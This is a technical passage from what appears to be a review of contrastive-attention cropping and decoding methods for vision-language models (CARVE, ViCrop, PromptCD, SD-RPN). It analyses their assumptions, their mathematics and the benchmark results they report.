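Bi and colleagues' tests with false statements, described earlier, show why changing the prompt alone may not be enough. They call it "stubborn knowledge" when a false statement raises the new answer's score but the old answer still scores higher.

The earlier example about the official language of France is a near miss. The false statement cut the lead of "French" over "English" from 7.06 to 0.52. If the scores without the statement served as the negative input, any γ above about 0.07 would be enough to make "English" win:

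−0.52 + 7.06γ > 0

Contrastive decoding can promote an answer that is already close to winning, but not one that the model considers very unlikely. For example, Bi and colleagues told a model that London is in Australia and asked which continent the band Blur comes from. The score of "Australia" rose from 13.7 to 18.1, but "Europe" still scored 22.7. This gap of 4.6 made "Australia" only about 1% as likely as "Europe", so a plausibility cut-off of 0.1 would exclude it however strong the contrast.

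The overall results show how much the contrast adds to a good prompt. On a version of the Natural Questions benchmark with false supporting texts, these shares of answers agreed with the supplied text:

| Model | Plain question | Better of two prompts | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9% | 74.4% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2% | 73.4% | 86.2% |
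| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4% | 82.6% | 90.4% |

For the two Llama models, prompting alone achieved about as much as the contrast. PromptCD suppressed remembered answers more consistently. With Llama 2, remembered answers made up 15.4% of answers under the better prompt and 6.4% with PromptCD. These results are for text, and PromptCD's visual half does not change how words are chosen, so they are weak evidence of how well the contrast would work on a picture of an eagle.

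### The reply from the attention side

Supporters of masking and cropping can accept that language priors cause errors and still defend their methods, because what triggers a prior is often elsewhere in the image. If the mask hides the pirate's hat and eyepatch, the remaining image shows a large bird on a shoulder, and the model is less likely to predict a parrot.

Vo and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When they removed the backgrounds from their altered images, without changing the models' output layers, the average accuracy of the five leading models rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. But most answers were still wrong, and the researchers decided what to keep, whereas CARVE has to find it with an attention map.

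The small model in the classifier experiment shows that weakening an expectation does not necessarily correct the answer. Cropping images to the legs reduced how often the model answered "four" for five-legged animals from 99% to 78%, but its accuracy on the whole set fell from 50% to 42%. Without the familiar animal in view, the model gave other wrong answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes the image. They take attention from the 10% of layers that best locate the evidence, smooth it into a mask, and darken the rest of the image to as little as half its brightness. Across eight models and four benchmarks of text and documents, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 points on average. Enlargement can't explain the gain, because the image keeps its size. Instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence changed the share by −0.6 to +0.8 points.

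This result fits poorly with the idea that the models were already using the image successfully. If they had already extracted everything they needed from the relevant region, darkening the surroundings should have helped only by weakening expectations about the scene. It may have done that, but reading a receipt doesn't usually involve strong expectations of this kind, and darkening may also have made the text easier to find. The masks for the LLaVA and InternVL models came from Qwen2.5-VL because of a memory problem, so their gains, including the largest one of 11.1 points, don't show that these models could locate the relevant region themselves.

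Masking is more clearly limited when the trigger is in the text. In the beach example, the caption mentions women playing something on a beach, and changing the photograph doesn't remove those words. Masking has the same limit when the trigger is the part of the image needed to answer the question. A tight crop of a four-striped Adidas logo still looks like an Adidas logo, so it can trigger the expectation of three stripes just as the full image did.

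## Does attention separate into a generic part and a task part?

Masking can weaken a misleading expectation only if the mask falls in the right place. The theory behind CARVE's way of choosing the place makes four assumptions:

- Attention under the question is a product, A(Q) = F_vis ⊗ F_sem(Q), and F_vis depends only on the image.
- Under a generic prompt, F_sem is flat, so A(G) is approximately F_vis.
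- F_vis is noise, so cancelling it loses nothing useful.
- F_vis is much larger than λ, so adding λ to the denominator hardly changes the ratio.

In ViCrop, Zhang and colleagues divide the maps to bring out attention that relates to the question, without assuming that attention is a product of a generic part and a task part. Bi and colleagues base PromptCD on the same assumptions as CARVE, so any problem with those assumptions affects both methods.

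In the first version of their paper, Ge and colleagues presented the theory as a proof that contrasting the two maps separates signal from noise. In the revised version, they call the product an assumption and a simplification of how attention works. They also concede that the flatness assumption may weaken on visually complex images, which are the images CARVE is meant to help with.

### A product always exists

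The original proof takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log A(Q) = log F_vis + log F_sem(Q)

It then sets F_sem to 1 under the generic prompt, so F_vis equals A(G) and F_sem(Q) = A(Q) / A(G). The algebra would be just as valid if A(G) were replaced with the attention map of an unrelated photograph, or with random positive numbers, because dividing A(Q) by any such map and then multiplying by the same map gives A(Q) again. Being able to write A(Q) as a product is therefore no evidence about the model.

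We can test the interpretation of the two factors by checking whether F_vis stays the same when the question changes and whether F_sem is high where the evidence is. Two findings give some support for a stable pattern. Kang and colleagues found bright spots in the same places for different words, and Song and colleagues found irrelevant regions that kept their high attention from layer to layer.

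But the pattern doesn't look the way the theory predicts. According to Ge and colleagues, the texture and colour of the image determine F_vis, which should make it brightest in the busy parts of a scene. The bright spots Kang and colleagues found were mostly in the background. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the brightest token was usually the top-left corner, where photographs don't usually have much texture.

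A stricter test would average the logarithms of the attention maps from many unrelated questions about one image. The question-specific parts should largely cancel out, leaving log F_vis plus a constant. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the generic map should have the same shape as this average. POPE has 18 questions for each of its 500 images, but they are all about whether some object is present, so a mixed set of questions would be better.

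### What happens in a single attention head

The equations of attention support the product better than the proof does, at least for one head. Let q_Q be the query at the position that opens the answer when the prompt is the question, and let q_G be the corresponding query under the generic prompt. The weights on visual token i are

α_i(Q) = exp(q_Q·k_i / √d) / Z_Q

α_i(G) = exp(q_G·k_i / √d) / Z_G

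where Z_Q and Z_G are the sums that make each set of weights, including those on text, add up to 1. The key k_i is the same in both runs, because the image comes before the prompt. Dividing gives

α_i(Q) / α_i(G) = (Z_G / Z_Q) × exp((q_Q − q_G)·k_i / √d)

The factor Z_G / Z_Q is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest depends only on the difference between the two queries, so anything they share cancels, including a component that puts attention on a blank wall.

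The first toy example, with four patches and one text token, shows this. For "What word is on the sign?", the scaled scores were 1 for the sky, 2 for the sign, 0 for the road, and 3 each for the wall and the text token. Suppose the generic prompt gives the same scores, except that the sign gets 0.

| Patch | Generic weight | Question weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.88 |
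| Shop sign | 0.022 | 0.144 | 6.47 |
| Road | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.88 |
| Blank wall | 0.447 | 0.392 | 0.88 |

The wall gets about 20 times as much attention as the road, but both have the same ratio. Their ratios are below 1 only because more attention goes to the sign, which leaves less for everything else.

Ge and colleagues point to the softmax as the reason the product is only a simplification. Within a single head, though, the softmax is what makes the product work, because its exponential turns a sum of scores into a product of weights. If q_0 is a part of the query that all prompts share, and u_Q is the rest, then

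exp(q_Q·k_i / √d) = exp(q_0·k_i / √d) × exp(u_Q·k_i / √d)

The two factors on the right correspond to F_vis and F_sem. However, a query can be split into these two parts in more than one way, and the generic query has its own remainder, u_G. The division therefore recovers F_sem(Q) / F_sem(G), which is proportional to F_sem(Q) only if u_G gives every visual token the same score. So the second assumption, that F_sem is flat under the generic prompt, is necessary even in the simplest case.

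### What else differs between the prompts

The formula also shows that the ratio reflects every difference between the prompts, including some unrelated to where the evidence is.

Position is one such difference. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL encode position by rotating each query and key by angles that depend on its place in the input. If the question is longer than the generic prompt, its answer starts farther from the image, so the query has a different rotation. The formula still holds if q_Q and q_G are the rotated queries, but part of their difference comes from prompt length alone. Padding the prompts to equal length would remove most of this effect for the first answer token.

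The ratio also depends on the type of task. A question about a shop sign prompts the model to read, while a request for a description may not, so the ratio could be high for all the text in the photograph, including a number plate and a poster. Dividing by the attention map for a different reading question might isolate the right text better, because it would also cancel the attention that reading questions share, which the generic prompt doesn't remove.

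CARVE uses several answer tokens, so its two runs also differ in the text generated so far. That text affects the queries for later tokens, but the image keys are still the same.

The derivation fails altogether if the prompt can change the visual tokens, because the two runs then have different image keys. This happens in InstructBLIP, where the network that condenses the image patches also receives the instruction. It could also happen in future models if their visual tokens can attend to a question that comes after them. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rule against attending to later positions is too rigid for visual tokens. Relaxing it for those tokens raised a text-overlap score on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, from 15.29 to 15.55.

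### Averaging over heads

ViCrop divides head-averaged maps, not the maps of individual heads, and CARVE likewise has a single map for each layer and token. The ratio of the averages is

R_i = Σ_h α_i^h(Q) / Σ_h α_i^h(G)

where h runs over the heads. If r_i^h is the ratio within head h, the same quantity can be written as

R_i = Σ_h w_i^h r_i^h, with w_i^h = α_i^h(G) / Σ_m α_i^m(G)

So R_i is a weighted average of the individual ratios, and each head's weight is its share of the generic attention on that token. A head that attends to a patch whatever the prompt therefore has much more influence on that patch's score than a head that attends to it only when the question requires it.

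This can rank the wrong patch first. In the following example, with made-up numbers, head 1's attention depends on the question, while head 2's stays the same whatever the question is. The rest of each head's attention goes elsewhere.

| Patch | Head 1, generic → question | Head 2, generic → question | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop sign | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1.45 |
| Road | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 2.00 |

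In head 1, attention to the sign rises tenfold and attention to the road threefold, so the sign should score much higher. After averaging, the road scores higher because head 2's constant attention to the sign dilutes the increase. Without head 2, the sign would score 10. The score therefore depends on the generic pattern that the division was supposed to remove.

The R³Sieve result described earlier fits this analysis. Cao and colleagues found that removing a combination of several generic maps gave better crops than dividing by a single map. If different heads have different generic attention patterns, a single average map can't represent them all.

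Dividing within each head before averaging would avoid the problem. In LLaVA-1.5, CARVE would then need 960 maps per pass instead of 30, but that is only about half a million numbers. Noise is probably the larger difficulty, because a head that gives almost no attention to the image can still have very large ratios. The software would therefore need a way to identify which heads are reliable. Averaging over heads first is cruder, but it limits the influence of heads that give the image little attention.

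### How even the generic map is

Ge and colleagues tested the flatness assumption on 500 TextVQA images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using layers 20 to 25. They measured how far each attention map was from a perfectly even one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ_i a_i ln(N a_i)

Here N is the number of visual tokens and a_i is the weight on token i, with the weights summing to 1. The divergence is 0 if every token has the same weight and ln N if one token has all the weight. It averaged 0.147 (standard deviation 0.094) for the generic prompt and 0.812 (standard deviation 0.271) for the questions.

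Questions clearly make attention more selective. A map with a divergence of 0.147 is about as spread out as one with attention divided evenly among 86% of the tokens and none on the rest. For a divergence of 0.812, the figure is 44%.

Ge and colleagues conclude that F_sem is nearly flat under a generic prompt, but they measured A(G), which is the product of F_vis and F_sem. If F_sem were perfectly flat and the image produced strong visual noise, A(G) would be uneven. If A(G) is nearly even, either both factors are nearly flat or their variations happen to cancel out. If both are nearly flat, the second assumption holds, but CARVE has very little noise to remove. Dividing by an even map also doesn't change the ranking, so a low divergence doesn't support the theory as a whole.

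One reply to this objection is that a low average divergence can hide a few tokens with very high attention. At the resolution of CARVE's accuracy tests, Qwen2.5-VL has 256 visual tokens. If one of them holds about 7% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the divergence is 0.147, even though that token has almost 19 times the average weight. With 1,024 tokens, a single token holding 5% has 51 times the average weight, and the divergence is 0.149.

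A broader pattern could produce the same average divergence. If half the tokens have 1.53 times the average weight and the other half have 0.47 times, the divergence is about 0.148. One half of the image then gets more than three times as much attention as the other, which could easily affect a crop. A histogram of the generic weights, or just the share held by the ten highest-weighted tokens, would help distinguish the two patterns.

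A further result in the first version of the paper shows what happens when the generic factor isn't flat. If every entry of F_sem under the generic prompt lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, and λ is negligible, the error in any token's score is at most

δ / (1 − δ)

times the largest true score. With δ = 0.1 the limit is about 11%, and with δ = 0.5 it is 100%. If the request for a description doubles the model's attention to the main object, δ is 1 and the formula gives no limit. The bound is correct, but applying it requires knowing δ, and a single generic map can't reveal how much of its unevenness comes from the prompt.

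### Sinks and registers

The case for cancelling generic attention is strongest for attention sinks. A common explanation for these sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect for the current word puts its weight on a token whose value vector has little effect on the output. That would explain why Kang and colleagues could block such tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with almost no loss of performance.

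Zhang and colleagues had a related phenomenon in mind when they introduced relative attention. They cite *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, in which Darcet and colleagues (2023) found that image encoders reuse a few patches as "registers" to store information about the whole image. These patches tend to be in plain background areas, where there is little local detail to lose. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 never receives the prompt, so any registers it creates are the same for every question about an image, which makes them a good match for a factor that depends only on the image.

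Registers can hold useful information, however, so they are not noise in the usual sense. A register in a patch of sky may encode that the photograph shows a busy street. Attention to that patch helps the model answer questions but is misleading for cropping, because the information isn't about the sky. Dividing by generic attention is reasonable for cropping, where the aim is to find a location, and the assumption that F_vis is noise holds only for that purpose.

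The division works well on a sink only if the sink is equally strong under both prompts. A head that responds to something relevant to the question may move weight away from its sink, which lowers the sink's ratio and helps the crop. But a head can also respond to much of the image under a description and to nothing under a narrow question. More of its weight then goes to the sink under the question, so the sink's ratio is above 1 and the blank wall looks relevant.

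### How much of the division survives λ

When an image has hundreds of tokens, few of them can meet the fourth assumption. If "much larger" than λ means at least ten times λ, a λ of 0.05 requires a generic weight of at least 0.5, and at most two tokens can have a weight that large.

CARVE's score can be written in terms of relative attention, R_i:

Â_i = R_i × A_i(G) / (A_i(G) + λ)

When λ is small compared with the generic weights, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to R_i, so the method applies nearly full contrast. Increasing λ weakens the contrast until the score is close to A_i(Q) / λ, which ranks the tokens as the raw question map does.

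The four-region photograph used earlier to introduce λ can show where the change happens. In the table below, each region has the same number of visual tokens, which share its weight equally, and λ stays at 0.05.

| Visual tokens in the image | λ as a multiple of the average weight | Score of each wall token | Score of each sign token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| 56 | 2.8 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
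| 256 | 13 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| 1,024 | 51 | 0.034 | 0.023 |

The sign ranks above the wall only when there are fewer than 56 image tokens. The Qwen models in CARVE's main tests had 256, and the LLaVA models had 576. Ge and colleagues use 1,024 when they estimate the method's memory needs.

A strong sink can still score higher than the target after the division. In an image with 256 tokens, a sink might have a weight of 0.07 under both prompts. With λ at 0.05, its score is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.05), or 0.58. A token on the target whose weight triples from 0.0035 to 0.0105 scores 0.20. Without λ, the sink would score 1 and the target token would score 3.

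CARVE's later steps may still produce the right crop, because they add up the scores in each connected region. If the sink is isolated and the target covers 20 such tokens, the target's total is 3.9, against 0.58 for the sink. But the target would also have won with the raw question map, by 0.21 to 0.07, so in a case like this, grouping neighbouring tokens is enough to deal with the sink without the generic prompt.

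This applies only if CARVE divides the raw weights. If the software first rescaled each map to an average weight of 1, the wall would score 0.88 and the sign 2.67, however many tokens the image had. The accuracy results suggest that the software may do something like this. CARVE gained about twice as much on TextVQA with the division as with masking by the raw question map, which is hard to explain if the division barely changes the ranking.

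### Division against subtraction

If generic attention were added to task attention instead of multiplied by it, subtraction would be the right way to remove it. Ge and colleagues compared subtraction with division on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same steps to make the new image in both cases. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | TextVQA | ChartQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 75.0 | 79.12 | 81.21 |
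| Subtraction | 78.4 | 79.84 | 81.90 |
| Division with λ | 82.0 | 79.96 | 82.50 |

With division, the model answered about 180 more of the 5,000 TextVQA questions correctly. The differences on the other two benchmarks are much smaller. CARVE scored 81.7% on TextVQA in the main tests and 82.0% here, so small changes in the setup may shift scores by more than the 0.12-point difference on ChartQA.

It's easy to see how subtraction can go wrong. For any token,

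A_i(Q) − A_i(G) = A_i(G) × (R_i − 1)

so subtraction multiplies the relative change by the token's generic attention. Suppose a sink rises from 0.050 to 0.060 and a token on the sign rises from 0.002 to 0.006. The differences are 0.010 and 0.004, so the sink comes first, although its attention rose by only a fifth while the sign's tripled. Ge and colleagues give the same explanation for their TextVQA result. They describe large leftovers in noisy regions that dominate the map after subtraction.

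The explanation works for relative attention, but not for CARVE's formula with unscaled weights. With a λ of 0.05, the sink scores 0.60 and the sign 0.12, so division wrongly ranks the sink above the sign, just as subtraction does. This is another reason to suspect either that the software rescales the maps or that division did better for some other reason.

The comparison shows that division produced more useful crops than subtraction for one model, but it doesn't establish that attention is a product. Subtraction also has advantages. For example, it is barely affected by large relative changes in tiny weights, and Zhu and colleagues improved accuracy with it after setting negative values to zero. The single-head formula is a better argument for division, because a shared score becomes a common factor there. Averaging over heads weakens that argument, so the choice of operation for averaged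 maps has to rest mainly on results like these.

Good crops are in any case weak evidence for the theory, because ViCrop's gradient-weighted maps produce them without a generic prompt.

### Choosing the generic prompt

The theory implies that the wording of the generic prompt shouldn't matter. If F_sem is flat for two different prompts, both maps equal F_vis up to a constant, so dividing by either should give the same crop, as long as λ is small. The five-prompt comparison by Ge and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tests this indirectly. They ran ten trials for each prompt, and the table lists the results from lowest to highest.

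| Generic prompt | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 72.4% | 0.8 |
| "Explain what appears in the image." | 74.8% | 1.7 |
| "What do you see in this image?" | 74.9% | 1.2 |
| "Provide a comprehensive overview of the image." | 75.2% | 1.4 |
| "Describe this image in detail." | 75.8% | 0.9 |
| "Write a general description of the image." | 77.2% | 0.6 |

All the prompts helped, which suggests that their maps share something useful. But the best prompt added 4.8 points and the worst added 2.4. With ten independent trials per prompt, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, though it is unclear what varied between trials. The main tests used greedy decoding, which normally gives the same answers each time, so repeated runs on the same questions should have agreed.

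If the difference is real, at least some of these prompts don't give a flat F_sem. None of them singles out a region, but each may lead the model to begin its response differently. One description might open with "The image shows", while the answer to "What do you see in this image?" might name the main object sooner. When the model is about to produce the word "dog", it may well attend to the dog, even if the prompt didn't mention one. CARVE uses attention from up to five generated tokens, so the first few words could make a noticeable difference.

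Prompt length and the pairing of tokens by position could also contribute. Comparing the generic maps would separate these possibilities better than comparing final accuracy. If two prompts produce maps that differ only by a constant factor at the first token but diverge later, the generated words cause the problem. If the maps differ by more than a constant factor at the first token, even with prompts of equal length, the prompts themselves direct attention to different places.

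### When generic attention is useful

Bi and colleagues describe the generic pattern as "visual saliency or noise", but removing saliency is very different from removing noise. People often ask about the objects that stand out in a scene, and for those questions the generic map may already highlight the right region.

Suppose a photograph shows a large dog beside a bench, and the question is what breed it is. These weights are again made up.

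| Region | Generic attention | Question attention | Ratio without λ | Ratio with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Bench | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The dog is far ahead in the raw question map, but plain division selects the grass because of a small shift in attention. The constant puts the dog back in front, but only narrowly. It helps most when, as here, the relevant region is bright under both prompts and small fluctuations elsewhere would otherwise decide the result.

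Taking a ratio also limits how high a salient region can score. The weights on the image add up to 1, so a region with 60% of the attention under the generic prompt can't have a ratio above 1.67, while one with 1% could in principle reach 100. Relative attention therefore favours small, inconspicuous targets, which helps on benchmarks such as TextVQA and V* but not for every question a user might ask.

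The published results don't show serious harm from this bias. ViCrop changed accuracy by less than a point on two general benchmarks with questions mostly about large objects. But ViCrop keeps the original image, so the model could still see the dog even if the crop showed only grass. CARVE removes the original, yet all four models in its main tests improved on A-OKVQA, which suggests that CARVE doesn't often discard the main object. These averages could still hide losses on questions about the most prominent thing in the picture. Sorting the questions by how much generic attention falls on the target would reveal any such losses.

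CARVE cannot detect such a case. When the two maps are nearly the same, the ratios are all similar and the contrast contains little information, but the method still keeps the top 30% of pixels. A simple safeguard would be to measure how much the maps differ and leave the image unchanged when the difference is small.

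## Does the contrast add anything to cropping and enlarging?

CARVE uses the contrast to choose a region of the image, masks and crops out everything else, and enlarges that region so that it covers more visual tokens. If most of the improvement comes from cropping and enlarging, any map that roughly locates the right region would work nearly as well, and the extra pass with a generic prompt would be hard to justify.

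### CARVE without the contrast

Ge and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by changing one part of the method at a time. In one version, they made the mask from the question's attention map without dividing by the generic map. In another, they left the image alone and changed the attention weights inside the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | TextVQA | ChartQA | ScienceQA |
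|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 75.0 | 79.12 | 81.21 |
| Attention changed inside the model | 77.1 | 79.56 | 82.10 |
| Mask from the raw question map | 78.6 | 79.92 | 82.30 |
| Full CARVE | 82.0 | 79.96 | 82.50 |

The last two rows differ only in the contrast. The contrast added about 17 correct answers on TextVQA (out of a random sample of 500 questions), one on ChartQA (out of 2,500) and four on ScienceQA (out of 2,017). Masking and enlarging with the raw map had already added about 18, 20 and 22 correct answers, respectively. The contrast therefore accounted for about half of the gain on TextVQA and very little on the other two benchmarks.

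A lead of 17 on 500 questions is suggestive, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often only one of the two versions was right. If that happened on fewer than about 65 questions, the lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the two versions disagreed as often as CARVE and the plain model did on V* (43 of 191 questions), chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. Two versions that both crop the image probably disagree less often than that, so the effect may well be real, though its size is uncertain.

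The earlier comparison of division with subtraction gives these same TextVQA scores for both the plain model and CARVE, so it probably used the same 500 questions. If so, division led by about 18 questions, rather than the 180 that the same percentage lead would mean on the full benchmark.

The ChartQA sample is large enough to put a limit on how much the contrast could be adding. If the two versions disagreed on a tenth of the questions, the 95% range for the contrast's true effect would run from about −1.2 to +1.3 points. The effect may be small because reading a chart often requires combining an axis, a legend and a bar, so no single region contains the answer.

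In Fu and colleagues' independent test, the contrast added only about one point on TextVQA. Across both results, it seems to add roughly one to four points on reading text.

### Removing the background and enlarging the rest

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of masking the background from the effect of cropping and enlarging. Changing attention inside the model comes closest to suppressing the background without enlarging anything, and it produced 2.1 of the 7.0 points on TextVQA. This is a rough guide at best, because lowering a patch's weight in some layers doesn't remove its influence through others. Two more versions would separate the effects, one that masks the background and keeps the rest at its original size, and one that crops and enlarges without masking.

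Zhang and colleagues also gave LLaVA-1.5 the machine-read text from each TextVQA photograph along with the question, which raised its accuracy without a crop to 59.8%. Adding a crop chosen by relative attention raised it to 63.95%, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 7.4 points when the model had to read the text itself. Better legibility could explain the part of the gain that disappeared when the text was supplied. The rest may come from showing the model which words in the photograph matter.

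### A trained region predictor

Ge and colleagues also compared CARVE with ViCrop and SD-RPN, a small network that predicts the relevant region. In *Catching the Details*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained SD-RPN on the vision-language model's own attention, without hand-marked regions or a generic prompt.

To make a training example, their software averages the attention from the model's answer to the image in the middle layers. It removes attention sinks, identified by their unusually long vectors. Tokens with at least a fifth of the highest remaining weight count as relevant. Tokens count as background if they have very little weight and lie outside a box drawn around the relevant ones. Training ignores the rest, because a middling weight could mean either. The network sits on top of the first 15 layers of LLaVA-1.5, so it can predict a region without running the whole model.

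The table gives scores in percent from Ge and colleagues' runs. DocVQA answers with small spelling errors get partial credit, and numerical ChartQA answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the right number.

| Model and benchmark | Plain | ViCrop | SD-RPN | CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DocVQA | 66.1 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ChartQA | 77.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
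| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScienceQA | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DocVQA | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | 79.1 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScienceQA | 81.2 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DocVQA | 19.8 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ChartQA | 17.9 | 18.1 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 59.1 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DocVQA | 24.4 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
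| LLaVA-1.5-13B, ChartQA | 18.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 21.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, ScienceQA | 61.7 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

CARVE did best in nine of these twelve rows, and in all eight further comparisons that count only exact matches on DocVQA and ChartQA. Many of its leads over SD-RPN are tiny. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, CARVE got four more ScienceQA questions right and gave eight more exact answers on the 1,000 DocVQA questions. Its lead on DocVQA with the 7B model is more convincing, where 63.0% of its answers were exact, compared with 57.6% for ViCrop, the next best.

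SD-RPN did considerably better in its developers' own tests. Shi, Pei and colleagues report that it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 21.5% to 34.2% on DocVQA and the 13B model from 23.5% to 39.4%, both well above CARVE's scores in the table. On TextVQA, it raised the 7B model from 46.1% to 58.8%, within a point of CARVE's result. The two groups used different DocVQA questions, so these figures don't establish that SD-RPN is better, but CARVE's advantage over it on LLaVA is doubtful.

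The same paper contains a rough test of the contrast. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, crops from raw attention raised TextVQA accuracy to 53.0%, while ViCrop reached 57.2%. On POPE, raw-attention crops lowered the score from 85.9 to 84.3, while ViCrop raised it to 88.0. These POPE scores combine the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. Both results favour the contrast. On V*, raw attention scored higher, at 57.6% against ViCrop's 52.4%, though the researchers had switched off ViCrop's block-by-block mapping for very large images. The raw-attention version could also take several crops, so the map wasn't the only difference.

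Adding sink deletion to SD-RPN's training raised its average over four benchmarks only from 61.4 to 62.4 and did not change its score on V*. Most of the method's nine-point gain came from the other steps.

### Outside tools

Ge and colleagues also compared CARVE with crops chosen by outside tools: the segmentation program SAM, the object detector YOLO, and CLIP. On TextVQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B, they report 58.2% for CARVE, about nine points above the best of these tools. The figures for the tools, the plain model and all three ViCrop maps match Zhang and colleagues' published ones to the second decimal, as do the running times. Ge and colleagues most likely copied them instead of repeating the runs. This is common practice, but small differences in setup could therefore account for some of the gap.

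ViCrop and the tool versions also kept the original image, which CARVE discards. CARVE's three-point lead over relative attention therefore combines the effects of the mask, the missing original image, the constant λ and the choice of layers and tokens, so we can't conclude from it that CARVE's map is better. ViCrop's gradient-weighted map, which needs no generic prompt, was only 2.1 points behind CARVE.

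Zhang and colleagues' tools did use the question, although Ge and colleagues attribute the tools' weak results to ignoring it. The CLIP version trims the image from one side at a time for 20 rounds, always keeping the trimmed version that CLIP rates most similar to the question. The YOLO and SAM versions also use CLIP to match regions with the question. The results were probably weak because CLIP learned to match images with captions, and "What brand is this?" doesn't describe the region that contains the answer. The tools helped the older InstructBLIP more, adding 3.0 to 6.1 points, but relative attention added 12.0.

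### The effect of input size

CARVE's Qwen results come from an unusually small input of 448 by 448 pixels, or 256 visual tokens. At original size, an average TextVQA photograph (954 by 818 pixels) would give about 1,000 tokens, and an average DocVQA page about 4,700. Shrinking a page of text to 256 tokens makes much of it unreadable, so any method that enlarges part of it afterwards will look useful.

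The table compares CARVE with the plain model at larger input sizes. The scores for 576 tokens are from Shi, Pei and colleagues, and those in the last column were published by Qwen2.5-VL's developers.

| Model and benchmark | Plain, 256 tokens | CARVE, 256 tokens | Plain, 576 tokens | Plain, near original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 72.8 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DocVQA | 66.1 | 74.9 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
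| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ChartQA | 77.9 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextVQA | 75.0 | 81.9 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DocVQA | 70.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | 79.1 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 87.3 |

Three groups produced these numbers using different prompts and partly different questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Even so, the plain model scores higher than CARVE in every row when given images near their original size. For the 7B model on TextVQA, the larger input adds 9.9 points and CARVE adds 6.9, so resolution alone would give about 1.4 times CARVE's gain. On DocVQA, it would give more than four times CARVE's gain.

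The low starting scores don't come from a fault in Ge and colleagues' setup. *CropVLM* (2025), which describes a separately trained cropping network, also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B with images of at most 448 by 448 pixels. The plain model scored 68.2% on TextVQA, 69.5% on DocVQA and 51.3% on V*, close to CARVE's starting scores.

The same effect appears on V*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.7% with CARVE, but 78.0% without it when Shi, Pei and colleagues allowed the model up to 4,096 visual tokens.

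Larger inputs require more computation, but so does CARVE. A pass with 576 visual tokens processes 2.25 times as many as a pass with 256, and CARVE needs three passes. With roughly the same computation, someone using Qwen2.5-VL could enlarge the whole input and get about the same accuracy as CARVE on TextVQA and much higher accuracy on documents. Cropping is more valuable for LLaVA-1.5 because its input size is fixed.

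Cropping can still help when the input is larger. With 576 tokens, SD-RPN raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 81.1% to 83.5% on TextVQA and from 70.2% to 76.9% on InfoVQA, a benchmark of dense infographics. With up to 4,096 tokens, it raised V* accuracy from 78.0% to 89.5%.

The evidence is less favourable for crops that rely on the contrast. Shen and colleagues ran ViCrop's relative attention on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also with up to 4,096 tokens. It left accuracy unchanged on V* and lowered it from 67.5% to 66.4% on HR-Bench 4K, which asks about small details in very large images. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 64.9% on the 8K version, whose images have about four times as many pixels and lose more detail when shrunk to fit.

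### When a crop makes the answer worse

CARVE's failure on relative depth, described earlier, happened even though the map was right, so a better contrast wouldn't have prevented it.

Some questions don't need a crop at all. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the model correctly identified the brown powder on a drink as cocoa from the full image, and adding a crop of the drink only cost time. To find such cases in advance, they measure the model's confidence in its first answer as the average probability of the answer's tokens:

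C = (1/T) Σ_t P(y_t)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and P(y_t) is the probability the model gave to the t-th token. Most answers that gained no confidence from a crop already had high confidence before it. The LookWise method therefore crops only when confidence C is below a threshold.

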